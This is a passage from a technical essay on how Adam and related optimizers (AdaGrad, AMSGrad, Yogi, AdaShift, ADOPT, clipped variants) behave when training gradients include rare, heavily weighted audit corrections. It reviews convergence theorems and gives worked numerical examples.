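Barakat and Bianchi (2018) propose a more practical approach in *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the Adam Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, shrinking 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 in proportion to the learning rate. Adam's averages then cover more past gradients as the steps get smaller, and v settles at the true mean squared gradient. In the long run, Adam spends nearly all its time close to stationary points of the expected objective, as long as the parameters don't diverge. For example, cutting the learning rate from the default 0.001 to 0.00001 would mean raising β2 from its default of 0.999 to 0.99999.

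### Counting audits

Zhang and colleagues advise raising β2 when Adam works badly, and raising it further for small batches. They don't claim that the power n⁵ is the best possible, and it has no practical use for audits. The 2022 paper estimates from MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs that a power nearer n³ would satisfy its proof in practice. The table compares both powers, without constants, with the break-even memory in the running example, again for independent picks.

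| Share of steps with an audit | n | Break-even memory in steps | n³ | n⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | about 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | about 100 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1 billion | 10¹⁵ |

In every row, the break-even memory covers one audit on average. The spread of a batch's weight in v depends on this number. Replacing n with 1/p in the formula for that spread gives a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2pM), where pM is the number of audits per memory length. This is 71% with one audit and 22% with ten. Ten audits were also enough to remove most of the error in the earlier examples. But all parameters share one β2, so it has to be large enough for whichever parameter needs the longest memory among those the developer cares about.

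When each step has many outputs, the expected number of audits in Adam's memory is the number of outputs per step times the audit probability times the memory length. Suppose a program samples 256 responses per step and audits each with probability 0.01%. About 2.5% of steps then contain an audit, nearly always just one. If an unaudited response contributes −1 to the gradient and an audited one contributes 2/0.0001 − 1 = 19,999, the batch average is −1 on most steps and about +77 on steps with an audit. This is the running example with p ≈ 0.026, so the break-even memory is about 39 steps. With β2 = 0.95, the memory covers half an audit on average and Adam moves the parameter the wrong way, while with β2 = 0.99 it covers 2.6 audits and Adam moves the parameter the right way.

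A memory long enough to cover ten audits would last about 390 steps, which corresponds to a β2 of 0.9974. That change is easy to make in a long run, though a longer memory slows recovery and raises the risk of loss spikes. But a run of 80 updates, like the longer of those in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, would contain only about two audits at this rate. That is too few to average over at any β2, so the developer would have to audit more often or sample more responses per step.

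## Gradient noise with infinite variance

Rare audits make gradient noise large, but its variance stays finite. Much of the recent theory of Adam drops the assumption of finite variance, because gradients in language-model training often look heavy-tailed, with extreme values so common that the variance may be infinite. For example, if the chance of a noise value above x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5, the average noise is well defined, but the average of its square keeps growing as more gradients arrive. Lee, Zaheer and Li (2025) point out in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that SGD can diverge under such noise.

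The theory replaces finite variance with a weaker condition, called a bounded q-th moment:

average of |g − ∇F|^q ≤ σ^q, for some q between 1 and 2

Here ∇F is the average gradient, σ measures the size of the noise, and q is the exponent, which is written p in the papers. At q = 2 this is the usual assumption of finite variance, and smaller values of q allow heavier tails.

### Where weighted audits fall

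If a reward of r/p arrives with probability p and is zero otherwise, its q-th moment is

p·|r/p|^q = |r|^q·p^(1−q)

Subtracting the mean first multiplies the moment by less than 2. The moment is finite for every p above zero, so a weighted audit never has infinite variance, but for any q above 1 the moment grows without limit as audits get rarer. The table gives σ, the q-th root of the moment, for r = 2.

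| Audit probability | σ at q = 2 | σ at q = 1.5 | σ at q = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 20 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 43 | 4.6 |

Infinite-variance theorems therefore apply to audits, but the important part is how their guarantees depend on σ. In *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, Oowada and Iiduka (2026) similarly note that picking examples from a fixed dataset always gives finite variance, but that this variance can grow without limit as the dataset gets larger if the examples originally came from a heavy-tailed source. Making audits rarer has the same effect as enlarging the dataset.

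A smaller q makes σ much smaller, as the table shows, but the theorems below also give slower convergence for smaller q. For audits, the slower convergence outweighs the smaller σ.

### AdaGrad without changes

Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, proved that AdaGrad converges for any q above 4/3 without clipping and without knowing q. The loss needs a lower bound and a gradient that doesn't change too fast, both standard assumptions. After T steps, the average size of the gradient is at most about

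σ / T^((3q−4)/(4q))

plus terms that shrink at least as fast, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the current gradient is correlated with AdaGrad's denominator, because the sum of squares there includes it. The same correlation sends Adam the wrong way. Liu compares the actual denominator with a substitute that depends only on earlier gradients, the true current gradient and a constant. This substitute is independent of the current noise, so dividing by it preserves the average direction. The rest of the proof bounds the error from the substitution. Earlier proofs set the constant to σ, which would work only for q above 1.5. Liu makes it grow with the length of the run, roughly as σ·T^(1/q−1/2), which extends the result down to q = 4/3.

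For audits, we can substitute σ = |r|·p^(1/q−1) into the bound, which gives

|r|·(pT)^(1/q) / (p·T^(3/4))

The product pT is the expected number of audits in the run. If it is above 1, the bound is smallest at q = 2, so the extension to infinite variance doesn't improve the guarantee for audits. At q = 2 the bound is |r|/(√p·T^(1/4)), which falls below |r| only after 1/p² steps, or 10,000 steps for p = 1% and 100 million for p = 0.01%.

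This is the only one of the 2026 results that covers an optimizer exactly as practitioners run it, but the optimizer is AdaGrad, which few of them use to train language models. AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients never decays, so its steps can't grow back between audits, but they also keep shrinking. If the first audit in the running example comes at step 100, θ has already risen by about 18 times the learning rate. AdaGrad later moves θ in the right direction but needs more than 30,000 steps to undo this rise, compared with a little over 2,000 for Adam with β2 = 0.999.

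Liu also proved a lower bound on the number of steps AdaGrad needs. It implies that, without advance knowledge of the problem, AdaGrad can't match the best methods for heavy-tailed noise.

### Adam with randomly scaled steps

*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) and *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Pang, 2026) prove convergence for Adam itself, again for q above 4/3. Both analyze a version that multiplies each step by an independent random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Liu's version is otherwise standard Adam, with bias correction and a separate v for each parameter. Pang's has a single v for the whole model, which is an average of the squared length of the full gradient.

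The random factor provides an exact identity. If z is the step before scaling and s the random factor, then

average of F(x + s·z) − F(x) = average of ∇F(x + s·z)·z

So the average change in the loss equals the average product of the step and the gradient at the new point. The proofs don't require the loss to be smooth, so they also cover losses with corners, such as those of ReLU networks.

The rest of the argument treats training as a repeated game. In each round Adam outputs a step z, then receives a gradient g, and its score is g·z, where lower is better. Its regret is its total score minus that of the best fixed step of length D, chosen with hindsight. That best step points against the sum of the gradients, so its average score per round is −D times the length of the average gradient. If Adam's regret is small, the loss must fall by almost D times that length per round. Since the loss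 can't fall forever, the average gradient over recent points must become small.

Adam fits this game because its step minimizes the sum of past losses, discounted by β1, plus a penalty on the step's squared length whose strength depends on √v. The proofs can handle infinite variance because the regret bound contains the average of √v rather than v. When q is below 2, the mean of v may be infinite, but the mean of √v is still finite. It is at most about G + σ·M^(1/q−1/2), where G bounds the size of the true gradient and M is the memory length.

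Longer memory reduces the contribution from the rest of the regret by a factor of M^(1/4). Multiplying by the bound on √v gives a noise term of σ·M^(1/q−3/4), which shrinks with longer memory only if q is above 4/3. Liu doesn't know whether this limit is real or comes from the method of proof.

If β1 and β2 are equal and fixed, Liu's bound on the gradient after unlimited training is about

G / M^(1/4) + σ·M^(1/q−3/4)

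For audits, the second term is |r|·(pM)^(1/q)/(p·M^(3/4)), the same expression as for AdaGrad with memory length in place of run length. Once the memory covers more than one audit on average, q = 2 again gives the best bound. For noise as large as in the running example, the bound is about 21/M^(1/4), which falls below the true gradient of 1 only when M is nearly 200,000 steps. However, a direct calculation with β1 = β2 = 0.99 shows that θ already falls by about 0.02α per step with a memory of 100 steps. The theorem correctly implies that longer memory helps, but it can't be used to choose the memory length.

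In Pang's theorem, the memory depends on the accuracy a developer wants. To reach a gradient one tenth as large as G + σ, the theorem sets the memory of m to 10,000 steps at q = 2 and to 10¹² steps at q = 1.5, and the memory of v must be at least as long. Because Pang uses a single v for all parameters, an audit's large gradient slows every parameter equally, so the parts that learn the task no longer move faster than the parts that the audits correct. This removes one of Adam's drawbacks for audits, but it also removes Adam's per-parameter scaling.

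Neither theorem quite covers Adam as practitioners run it, because they don't multiply its steps by random numbers. Liu calls this a limitation and leaves ordinary learning-rate schedules as an open problem. But the random factor is independent of the gradients and averages 1, so it doesn't change the Adam vector field and isn't what makes Adam converge in the presence of audits. If Adam moves the wrong way on average without the factor, it still does with it.

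### Adam with a memory that grows during training

Oowada and Iiduka analyze Adam without needing a random factor. They include bias correction and a separate v for each parameter, but they let β1 fall to 0 and β2 rise to 1 as the learning rate shrinks, whereas practitioners usually keep both fixed.

Their theorem also limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change:

‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖^h, with 1 + h ≤ q

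Most convergence proofs use h = 1, called Lipschitz smoothness. In this theorem, h = 1 requires q = 2, which excludes infinite variance, and the paper lists this as a limitation. However, the theorem also assumes that the true gradient stays below some limit G during training. If this limit holds everywhere, no two gradients differ by more than 2G, so a loss that satisfies the smoothness condition with h = 1 also satisfies it for every smaller h, with a different L. The theorem then covers infinite variance for such a loss, at a slower rate.

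In the schedule with the best rate, the memory of v grows faster than the number of steps. With h = 1 and the settings from the paper's experiments, this memory is about 5,600 steps long at step 4,000. New gradients enter v with less and less weight, so v almost stops changing. Adam then behaves like SGD with a fixed learning rate for each parameter, so a weighted audit has its full effect on the update.

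Oowada and Iiduka tested the condition on an artificial loss with 500 parameters, using 100 combinations of h and tail heaviness and 20 runs of 4,000 steps for each. Nearly all the 35 best combinations satisfied the condition. But h also determined the schedules for the learning rate and β2, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. The noise was also symmetric, so it couldn't produce the bias that skewed audits cause.

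A separate theorem covers fixed datasets. It suits audits better because it requires only a limit on the size of each gradient. However, one of its constants is proportional to 1/ε⁴ and exceeds 10⁴⁵ with the default ε and a largest gradient of 199.

### Comparing the guarantees

The last two columns show how many times longer a run must be to halve the guaranteed bound on the gradient, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorems measure the gradient in slightly different ways, so the comparison is rough.

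| Result | Optimizer | Departure from usual practice | q = 2 | q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, AdaGrad | AdaGrad | none | 16 | 4,096 |
| Liu, Adam | Adam | random step scaling, β1 = β2 close to 1 | 91 | 93,000 |
| Pang | Adam with a single v | random step scaling, β1 and β2 close to 1 | 91 | 93,000 |
| Pang, clipped steps | Adam with a single v | as above, plus a limit on step length | 11 | 23 |
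| Oowada and Iiduka | Adam | β1 falls to 0, β2 rises to 1 | 64 | 1,024 (with h = 0.5) |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real runs may converge much faster.

None of these results contradicts the examples in which Adam moves in the wrong direction, because those examples fix β2 first. In the new theorems for Adam, β2 depends on the accuracy or the length of the run, or rises during training. For any fixed audit probability, the number of audits in Adam's memory then grows without limit, which removes the correlation between gradient and denominator. With a fixed β2, Liu's bound never reaches zero, which is consistent with Adam converging to the wrong point when the penalties are 0 or 100.

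### Clipping the gradient

The older remedy for heavy tails is to clip gradients at a threshold τ. *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues, 2024) shows why Adam might need clipping even when the variance is finite. In the paper's example, the only noise is a rare, very large value at the first step, which slows Adam for the rest of the run, much like Jin and colleagues' spike. The number of steps then has to grow like a power of 1/δ to keep the chance of failure below δ.

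Chezhegov and colleagues clip the gradient before using it to update m and v. With clipping, the number of steps needed grows only as a power of log(1/δ), for every q above 1. They also fine-tuned a small language model, ALBERT, 100 times on each of two tasks. Clipping made the validation loss much more consistent between runs on CoLA, where the gradient noise had heavier tails, but made little difference on RTE, where the tails were lighter.

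Liu argues that these theorems don't explain why ordinary Adam works. Most of them use a delayed denominator, built only from earlier gradients, which removes the correlation. The theorem for Adam without a delay uses a single v for the whole model, assumes the loss has an upper limit, and sets the threshold using q, which is unknown in practice.

Clipping is a bigger problem when the extreme value is an audit, as with SPAM's limit of about 71 in the running example. More generally, clipping at any τ between 1 and 199 changes the average gradient there to

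0.99·(−1) + 0.01·τ

The average clipped gradient is positive only if τ is above 99. Below that, no choice of β2 can fix Adam, because a longer memory only makes it follow this average more closely.

*Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) proves a similar result for a loss with a minimum. If the noise takes two values of different sizes and the clipping threshold τ lies between those sizes, SGD with clipping converges to a point away from the minimum. For the penalties of 0 or 100, the formula puts that point at τ/99 if we ignore the factor of 2 in the gradient. With τ = 10, θ settles at 0.10 instead of 1.

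*Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) describes the choice of threshold as a compromise, since a higher threshold reduces the bias but increases the variance. In the running example, raising τ from 10 to 199 changes the average gradient from −0.89 to the correct +1, but also raises the variance from 1.2 to 396. In audits, nearly all of the variance comes from the signal that the developer wants to keep, so lowering the threshold can't reduce the variance much without also removing much of that signal.

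*High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) bounds the bias from clipping at a threshold τ by σ^q·τ^(1−q), for noise with a finite moment of order q above 2. Weighted audits have finite moments of every order, so the bound becomes |r|·(|r|/(pτ))^(q−1). It guarantees a bias smaller than |r| only if τ is larger than |r|/p, which is the size of the weighted audit, and a threshold that high doesn't clip the audit.

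Many convergence proofs avoid a permanent bias by letting the clipping threshold grow. Lee and colleagues do this for distributed training, where each machine takes several clipped steps before RMSProp, AdaGrad or Adam combines the results. In their RMSProp theorem, the threshold must grow more slowly than t^(1/4), so a threshold that starts at 1 would need more than 96 million steps to pass 99. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) notes that theory often requires growing or very large thresholds, while practitioners use small constant ones.

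Lee and colleagues also propose BiClip, which cuts large gradients and raises very small ones to a lower threshold. They designed it to imitate Adam without the memory needed to store v. For audits, BiClip is worse than ordinary clipping if the lower threshold is above 1, because it strengthens the flawed reward's steady −1 while weakening the +199.

Clipping each response's gradient has a very different effect from clipping the batch average. Suppose a batch has 256 responses, the program audits each with probability 1%, and τ is 5. Clipping each response separately gives an average gradient of −0.94, so the audits have almost no effect. Clipping the batch average changes only about 0.5% of steps, because an average above 5 requires at least eight audits in one batch. Per-sample clipping, which the 2026 paper recommends for heavy-tailed noise, is a poor choice for audited rewards unless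 the program exempts the audit corrections, which is easy because it knows which responses it audited.

Pang limits the length of Adam's step instead of the length of the gradient. Pang applies the limit after m has averaged the gradients, so an audit's gradient keeps its full weight relative to the ordinary gradients in m. The limit can shorten the long steps that follow an audit, but it can't reverse their direction.

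## Optimizers redesigned for the rare large gradient

A developer who knows the audit probability can choose β2 to match. Several groups have instead changed Adam's update rule so that one β2 works on every problem. Adam fails because a large gradient raises v as it arrives, and v has fallen again by the time many of the small gradients arrive. AMSGrad and Yogi keep v from falling quickly. AdaShift and ADOPT let v fall but exclude the current gradient from the v used to scale it.

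The running example is a fair test for all of these optimizers. Below, β2 is 0.95 and β1 is 0 unless stated otherwise. With these settings, Adam raises θ by 0.28α per step, although θ should fall.

### AMSGrad keeps the largest v

AMSGrad stores one more number per parameter, the largest v so far, and divides by its square root:

```
v     ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
v_max ← max(v_max, v)
θ     ← θ − α·m / √v_max
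```

Until the first audit, this optimizer behaves the same as Adam, and θ rises by about 99α on average. The first audit raises v to 1,981, and v_max never falls below that afterward. An ordinary gradient then moves θ by at most 0.022α, and an audit moves it by at most 4.5α. Both gradients are divided by nearly the same number, so audits keep their full size relative to ordinary gradients, and θ falls by about 0.022α per step on average.

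That speed then drops, because v_max rises whenever audits come close together. After 10,000 steps, v_max is typically about 4,800, and θ falls by only 0.014α per step. Undoing θ's initial rise takes about 6,000 steps, compared with a little over 2,000 for ordinary Adam with β2 = 0.999.

AMSGrad also scales badly as audits get rarer. For a small audit probability p, the largest squared gradient is about 4/p² and the mean square is about 4/p. AMSGrad's divisor follows the largest, so its speed is roughly proportional to p. With a long memory, Adam's divisor follows the mean square, so its speed is proportional to √p. If a developer using AMSGrad audits a tenth as often, the run has to be about ten times as long, so the total number of audits stays about the same.

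Reddi and colleagues proved that AMSGrad's average regret, measured against the best fixed parameter setting, goes to zero on convex losses. The proof requires that the parameters and gradients stay within fixed limits, the learning rate is α/√t and β1 decays during training. After T steps, the main term in the bound on this average is proportional to √v_max/√T, so a v_max of 4,800 instead of the mean square of 397 makes the run needed for a given bound about 12 times as long. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to non-convex losses, again for bounded gradients, in *On the Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*.

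Heilman and Mohanty note that their counterexample to Adam doesn't carry over straightforwardly to AMSGrad, since the counterexample needs v to rise and fall in every cycle. So the repair works, but in practice it seems to have drawbacks even without audits. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed AdaShift, found that AMSGrad trained more slowly than Adam and had lower test accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, with both an 18-layer and a 100-layer network.

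### Yogi lets v fall in small amounts

Yogi, by Zaheer, Reddi and colleagues, in *Adaptive Methods for Nonconvex Optimization*, allows v to come down again, but slowly. Its rule is

v ← v − (1 − β2)·sign(v − g²)·g²

Adam removes a fixed percentage of v at each step, while Yogi removes an amount that depends only on the current gradient. On an ordinary step of the running example, Yogi removes 0.05, so v would need about 39,600 steps to fall from 1,981 back to 1 if no further audit came. Under Adam, most of the excess is gone after 150 steps.

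Because audits keep coming, v falls very little between them. Each audit adds about 1,980 to v, and the 99 or so ordinary steps before the next one remove only about 5. After roughly 20 audits, v reaches 39,601, the squared size of an audit gradient. Above that level, the sign in the rule flips and an audit lowers v by 1,980, so v stays within about 5% of 39,601. Yogi then divides every gradient by about 199. An audit moves θ by α, an ordinary gradient moves it by 0.005α, and on average θ falls by 0.005α per step.

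Yogi moves in the right direction, but at only about a third of AMSGrad's speed after 10,000 steps and a tenth of the speed of Adam with unlimited memory. It was designed to reduce v more gradually than Adam does, but on these gradients it takes smaller steps than even AMSGrad. This is because Yogi's v settles where the squared gradients above it and those below it have equal totals, rather than at their mean. Here the audits make up almost the entire total, so v settles at the scale of their squared gradients, far above the mean.

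Yogi's guarantee is weak for audits. It bounds the average squared gradient by a term that vanishes with longer training plus a constant times the noise variance σ². In the running example, the variance is 396 and the true squared gradient is 1, so the bound is uninformative with one output per step. Averaging over b outputs divides the variance by b, so a useful bound would take several hundred outputs per step. Zaheer and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for Adam without momentum. Both theorems require 1 − β2 to be at most ε²/(16G²), where G is the largest gradient. With G = 199 and the paper's ε of 10⁻³ for Yogi, they require a memory of more than 600 billion steps.

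Zaheer and colleagues advise starting v at the squared gradient averaged over a fairly large batch instead of at zero, which is useful whichever optimizer a developer picks. If that batch includes enough audits to put v near 397, θ rises by about 5α instead of 99α before the first audit in training.

Zaheer and colleagues report that Yogi, with only the learning rate and β2 tuned, beat Adam on several tasks. One was training a 2.8-million-parameter autoencoder to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. Adam's result there depended on ε, and they say the usual tiny value made its steps too variable. A tiny ε may not be a problem everywhere. Savarese (2025), in *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning*, found that a large ε was best for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 but a small one for an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences.

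### Dividing by an earlier v

Zhou and colleagues thought that holding v nearly constant gave up too much of what makes Adam useful. AdaShift updates v with the gradient from n steps ago and computes m by averaging only the n most recent gradients, so no gradient is in both m and v at the same time. If gradients at different steps are independent, m and v are also independent.

The theorem covers a finite set of losses drawn repeatedly, with β1 = 0 and a fixed learning rate. If v has a fixed distribution and is independent of the current gradient, every gradient gets the same expected multiplier, so the average step has the same direction as SGD's. The paper doesn't give a convergence bound for neural networks.

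To test whether independence is realistic, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and recorded the gradients of one layer over the last ten epochs. The correlation between a squared gradient and v was 0.44 under Adam and about −0.01 under AdaShift. They also ran the random counterexample with a large gradient of 101, a mean of 0.02 and β2 = 0.999. Adam moved in the wrong direction, while AMSGrad and AdaShift moved in the right one, with AdaShift moving faster. AdaShift matched or slightly outperformed Adam on CIFAR-10, and it scored higher than both Adam and AMSGrad on a translation task.

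Most of these experiments used a version of AdaShift that also differs from Adam by computing a single v for each layer, from the layer's largest squared gradient. This could help with audits if another parameter in the layer always has large gradients, because v then can't fall back to 1 between audits. If that parameter's gradient always has size 20, v stays at about 400 or more, and an audit gradient of 199 moves θ by at most about 10α. But the parameters within a layer then lose their separate scaling.

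The delay doesn't have to be long. Savarese found that "Delayed Adam" converged on an artificial problem where ordinary Adam fails, as did a version of Adam in which ε changes during training.

### ADOPT's average step

AdaShift has an awkward trade-off in n. With a small n, m averages few gradients, and with a large n, v is out of date. Taniguchi, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *ADOPT*, avoid it by changing the order of the operations:

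```
m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g / max(√v, ε)
θ ← θ − α·m
v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
```

ADOPT divides each new gradient by √v from the previous step, adds the result to m, and then updates v with the original gradient.

To see why this fixes the direction, take β1 = 0 and suppose that everything up to the previous step has already happened. The old v is then a known number, and only the new gradient g is random. Its average is the true gradient at the current parameters. Therefore

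average next step, given the past = −α · E[g] / √v

The divisor is positive, so for each parameter the average step has the opposite sign to the true gradient, whatever β2 is. Averaging over the past as well gives

average step = −α · E[g] · E[1/√v]

Unlike Adam's average step, ADOPT's has no covariance term. Momentum doesn't change the average, because m is a weighted average of gradients that ADOPT has already divided in this way. The average step is zero exactly where the average gradient is zero. In the example with penalties of 0 or 100, ADOPT therefore settles at the true mean of 1, while Adam with β2 = 0.95 settles at 0.0025.

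In the running example, E[1/√v] is about 0.32, so θ falls by about 0.32α per step, more than six times as fast as under Adam with unlimited memory. The first audit also undoes the whole initial rise, as it would under SGD, because v is still 1 when the audit arrives.

Both changes are necessary. Suppose β1 is 0.9 and the program uses the old v but still divides after averaging, as Adam does. The current gradient is then independent of v, but the earlier gradients, which make up nine-tenths of m, are not, and θ rises by about 0.21α per step. If the program divides first but uses the current v, θ rises by 0.28α per step. Taniguchi and colleagues also found that removing either change made ADOPT fail in a simulation with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999.

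The simulated gradient is k² with probability 1/k and −k otherwise, so its mean is always 1. With k = 10, Adam reached the right answer only with β2 = 0.999, the largest value tested. With k = 50, it failed even at that value. The break-even condition for random audits predicts both results, since it requires a memory of more than 55 steps for k = 10 and more than 1,275 for k = 50. ADOPT converged quickly for every β2 tested in both cases. AMSGrad also moved in the right direction but became very slow at k = 50, which is consistent with its dependence on the largest squared gradient instead of the mean square.

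The convergence theorem covers any β1 and β2 below 1. It makes the usual assumptions about the loss and also requires the mean squared gradient to stay below some G². With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, a measure of the squared gradient then falls like 1/√T, as it does for SGD. For Adam without momentum, Taniguchi and colleagues' bound has an extra term that depends on β2 and does not go to zero.

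The convergence rate holds for any β2, but one of the constants in the bound is proportional to 1/ε. With the paper's recommended ε of 10⁻⁶, β1 = 0.9, the mean square from the running example and the other constants set to 1, the bound drops below 1 only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps. The factor 1/ε appears because the old v can be close to zero, in which case it does not limit the size of the update.

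### Steps of 199 learning rates

Adam includes the current gradient in v, which limits the length of its steps. ADOPT does not, so its steps can be much longer. In the running example, an audit that directly follows another audit moves θ by 4.5α, but an audit after a gap of 100 steps moves it by 54α, and one after 150 steps by about 142α. The longest possible step is 199α, the same as for SGD. Gaps of 150 steps or more are common, so steps of about 142α or more are common too. Momentum with β1 = 0.9 only spreads each move over several steps. The first is up to 19.9α, and the total can still reach 199α.

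ADOPT's speed comes with a lot of noise. It needs around 1,000 steps before its average movement exceeds its random scatter, while SGD needs about 400. ADOPT can also give one audit over 40 times the weight of another, depending on the time since the previous audit, whereas SGD weights all audits equally. The differences in weight average out, but uneven weighting makes poor use of expensive audits.

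A longer memory makes the steps more even. Taniguchi and colleagues recommend β2 = 0.9999, which gives a memory of 10,000 steps. Once v has settled near 397, an audit moves θ by about 10α and the average speed is 0.050α. But that memory covers about 100 audits, so plain Adam would also handle the running example almost perfectly. ADOPT's main advantage over Adam comes when audits are too rare for any practical memory to cover, or close to a stationary point, where Adam's bias remains.

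### When audits aren't independent

The argument for ADOPT's direction assumes that the new gradient is random given the past. Shuffling the data violates this assumption slightly, because a batch can't appear again until the next pass. Taniguchi and colleagues give an example with three gradients, 1.9, −1 and −1, in which the parameter should rise. With β1 = β2 = 0 and a new random order for each pass, it falls by about 0.22α per pass. They recommend drawing batches independently when the dataset is small, but saw no such failures in their larger experiments, which used shuffling.

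Evenly spaced audits are a bigger problem. With one audit every 100 steps, v is always at its lowest just before an audit, so ADOPT gives audit gradients about 2.7 times the average multiplier of ordinary ones. In the running example this only makes θ fall faster, by 0.44α per step, but near a stationary point it would push the model past the correct setting, as if the penalties were too large. A developer who switches to ADOPT from Adam, which benefits from even spacing, should therefore go back to random audits. The audit probability can still change during training, as long as the program divides by the probability that applied at that step.

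### What the clipping does to audits

In November 2024 Taniguchi and colleagues added clipping to their software because some users had found early training unstable, according to its download page, PyPI's *ADOPT* (2024). The likely cause was parameters with almost no gradient at first, such as those of a last layer that starts at zero. Their v is tiny, so the next gradient produces a very large step. The new version, which the page recommends over the original, limits g/√v for each parameter to between −c and c, where c is t^(1/4) at step t. The optimizer library Optax uses the same limit by default and recommends clipping especially for training from scratch.

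The theorem still holds with clipping. Clipping adds a term to the bound that is proportional to the average of 1/c² over the run, and with c = t^(1/4) this average shrinks like 1/√T, as fast as the rest of the bound. But the term also contains the factor G⁴/ε³, which is about 10²³ in the running example, so the optimizer could take bad steps for a very long time without violating the guarantee.

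In the running example, the clipping limit is 3.2 at step 100 and 10 at step 10,000, while an unclipped audit gradient averages 64 after the division. The limit must reach about 60 before audits outweigh the ordinary steps, so with β2 = 0.95, clipped ADOPT moves θ the wrong way for more than 10 million steps. The guarantee that ADOPT moves in the right direction for any β2 starts to hold only after that.

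β2 = 0.9999 is much safer, but not from the first step. ADOPT has no bias correction and starts v at the first squared gradient, which is usually 1 here. Early audits look huge compared with that v and lose most of their size to the limit. θ rises on average for nearly 5,000 steps, and clipping affects typical audits until about step 16,000. If v starts at 397 instead, the wrong movement ends after about 600 steps and adds up to only 6α. A developer can also turn clipping off in the software, though this brings back the instability it was meant to cure. Short reinforcement learning runs are the most exposed, because after 80 updates the limit is still only 3.

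### ADOPT and Adam on real tasks

Taniguchi and colleagues ran their experiments with the original, unclipped ADOPT. The gains over Adam were mostly small. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they trained an image classifier called a Swin Transformer with the standard settings for AdamW and changed only the optimizer:

| Test accuracy | After 200 epochs | After 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
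| AdamW | 79.29% | 81.26% |
| AMSGrad | 78.91% | 81.17% |
| ADOPT | 79.62% | 81.50% |

LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 35.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions raised the score to 41.2 with Adam and 42.13 with ADOPT. ADOPT also did slightly better than Adam in reinforcement learning on a simulated running robot.

When pretraining the language model GPT-2 with the usual batch size of 480, both optimizers worked. With a batch size of 96, Adam's loss spiked early and training failed, while ADOPT stayed stable. Taniguchi and colleagues attribute the failure to the smaller batch's noisier gradients, which make the non-vanishing term in Adam's bound matter. That is plausible, but they don't describe retuning Adam for the smaller batch. Smaller batches generally call for a larger β2, so giving Adam a longer memory might also have prevented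 the failure.

None of these runs contained audits or similarly skewed rewards, so they mainly show that the redesign does no harm in ordinary training. That evidence hasn't been enough to displace Adam so far. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that unmodified Adam remains exceptionally popular despite its many variants, and they list Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek among the language models trained with it.

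The table compares the methods on the running example, with β2 = 0.95, β1 = 0 and random audits. The memory column counts storage beyond Adam's m and v.

| Method | Average direction | Ordinary steps after an audit | Largest single step | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Wrong | Very short, then mostly recovered after about 150 steps | About 4.5α | None |
| AMSGrad | Right | Very short for good | About 4.5α | One number per parameter |
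| Yogi | Right | Very short, and shorter still over the first 20 audits | About 4.5α | None |
| AdaShift, one v per parameter | Right | As with Adam, but n steps later | About 199α with n = 1, less with more averaging | The last n gradients, in place of m |
| ADOPT, original | Right | As with Adam, but one step later | About 199α | None |
| ADOPT, default clipping | Wrong for over 10 million steps, then right | As with Adam, but one step later | t^(1/4) learning rates at step t, up to 199α | None |

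## Rare words in language modelling

In the cases so far, Adam weakens a rare signal, but researchers first developed adaptive methods to strengthen such signals. *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Hazan and Singer, 2011) introduced AdaGrad to find "needles in haystacks", features that rarely appear but are very predictive when they do. A rare word in a movie review can be such a feature.

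Suppose AdaGrad, with learning rate α, updates a weight whose gradient is G when a particular word appears and zero otherwise. At the word's nth appearance, the sum of squared gradients is n·G², so the weight moves by α/√n. Steps without the word don't change the sum, so the first appearance moves the weight by a full α even if it comes at step 100,000. If the word appears on a share p of T steps, its weight moves by about 2α√(pT) in total, while a weight with gradient G on every step moves by about 2α√T. The rare word's weight therefore moves about √p times as far as the other weight, compared with p times as far under SGD.

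### Gradient descent and rare words

Language models must learn many rare words. They predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The kth most common token has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare tokens together make up a large share of the text, even though each one accounts for very little of it.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency and split them into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the data. Adam reduced the loss on all ten groups. SGD made little or no progress on the groups of rare tokens, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest group was still higher than at the start.

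One experiment tested whether frequency was the cause by using an unbalanced set of images. The set combined the ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and about 10,000 new classes with five images each. The new images were copies of digits with a small barcode in one corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. When trained only on the barcoded images, gradient descent learned them within 200 steps, so they weren't inherently difficult. Each step used the full dataset, which rules out random sampling as the explanation.

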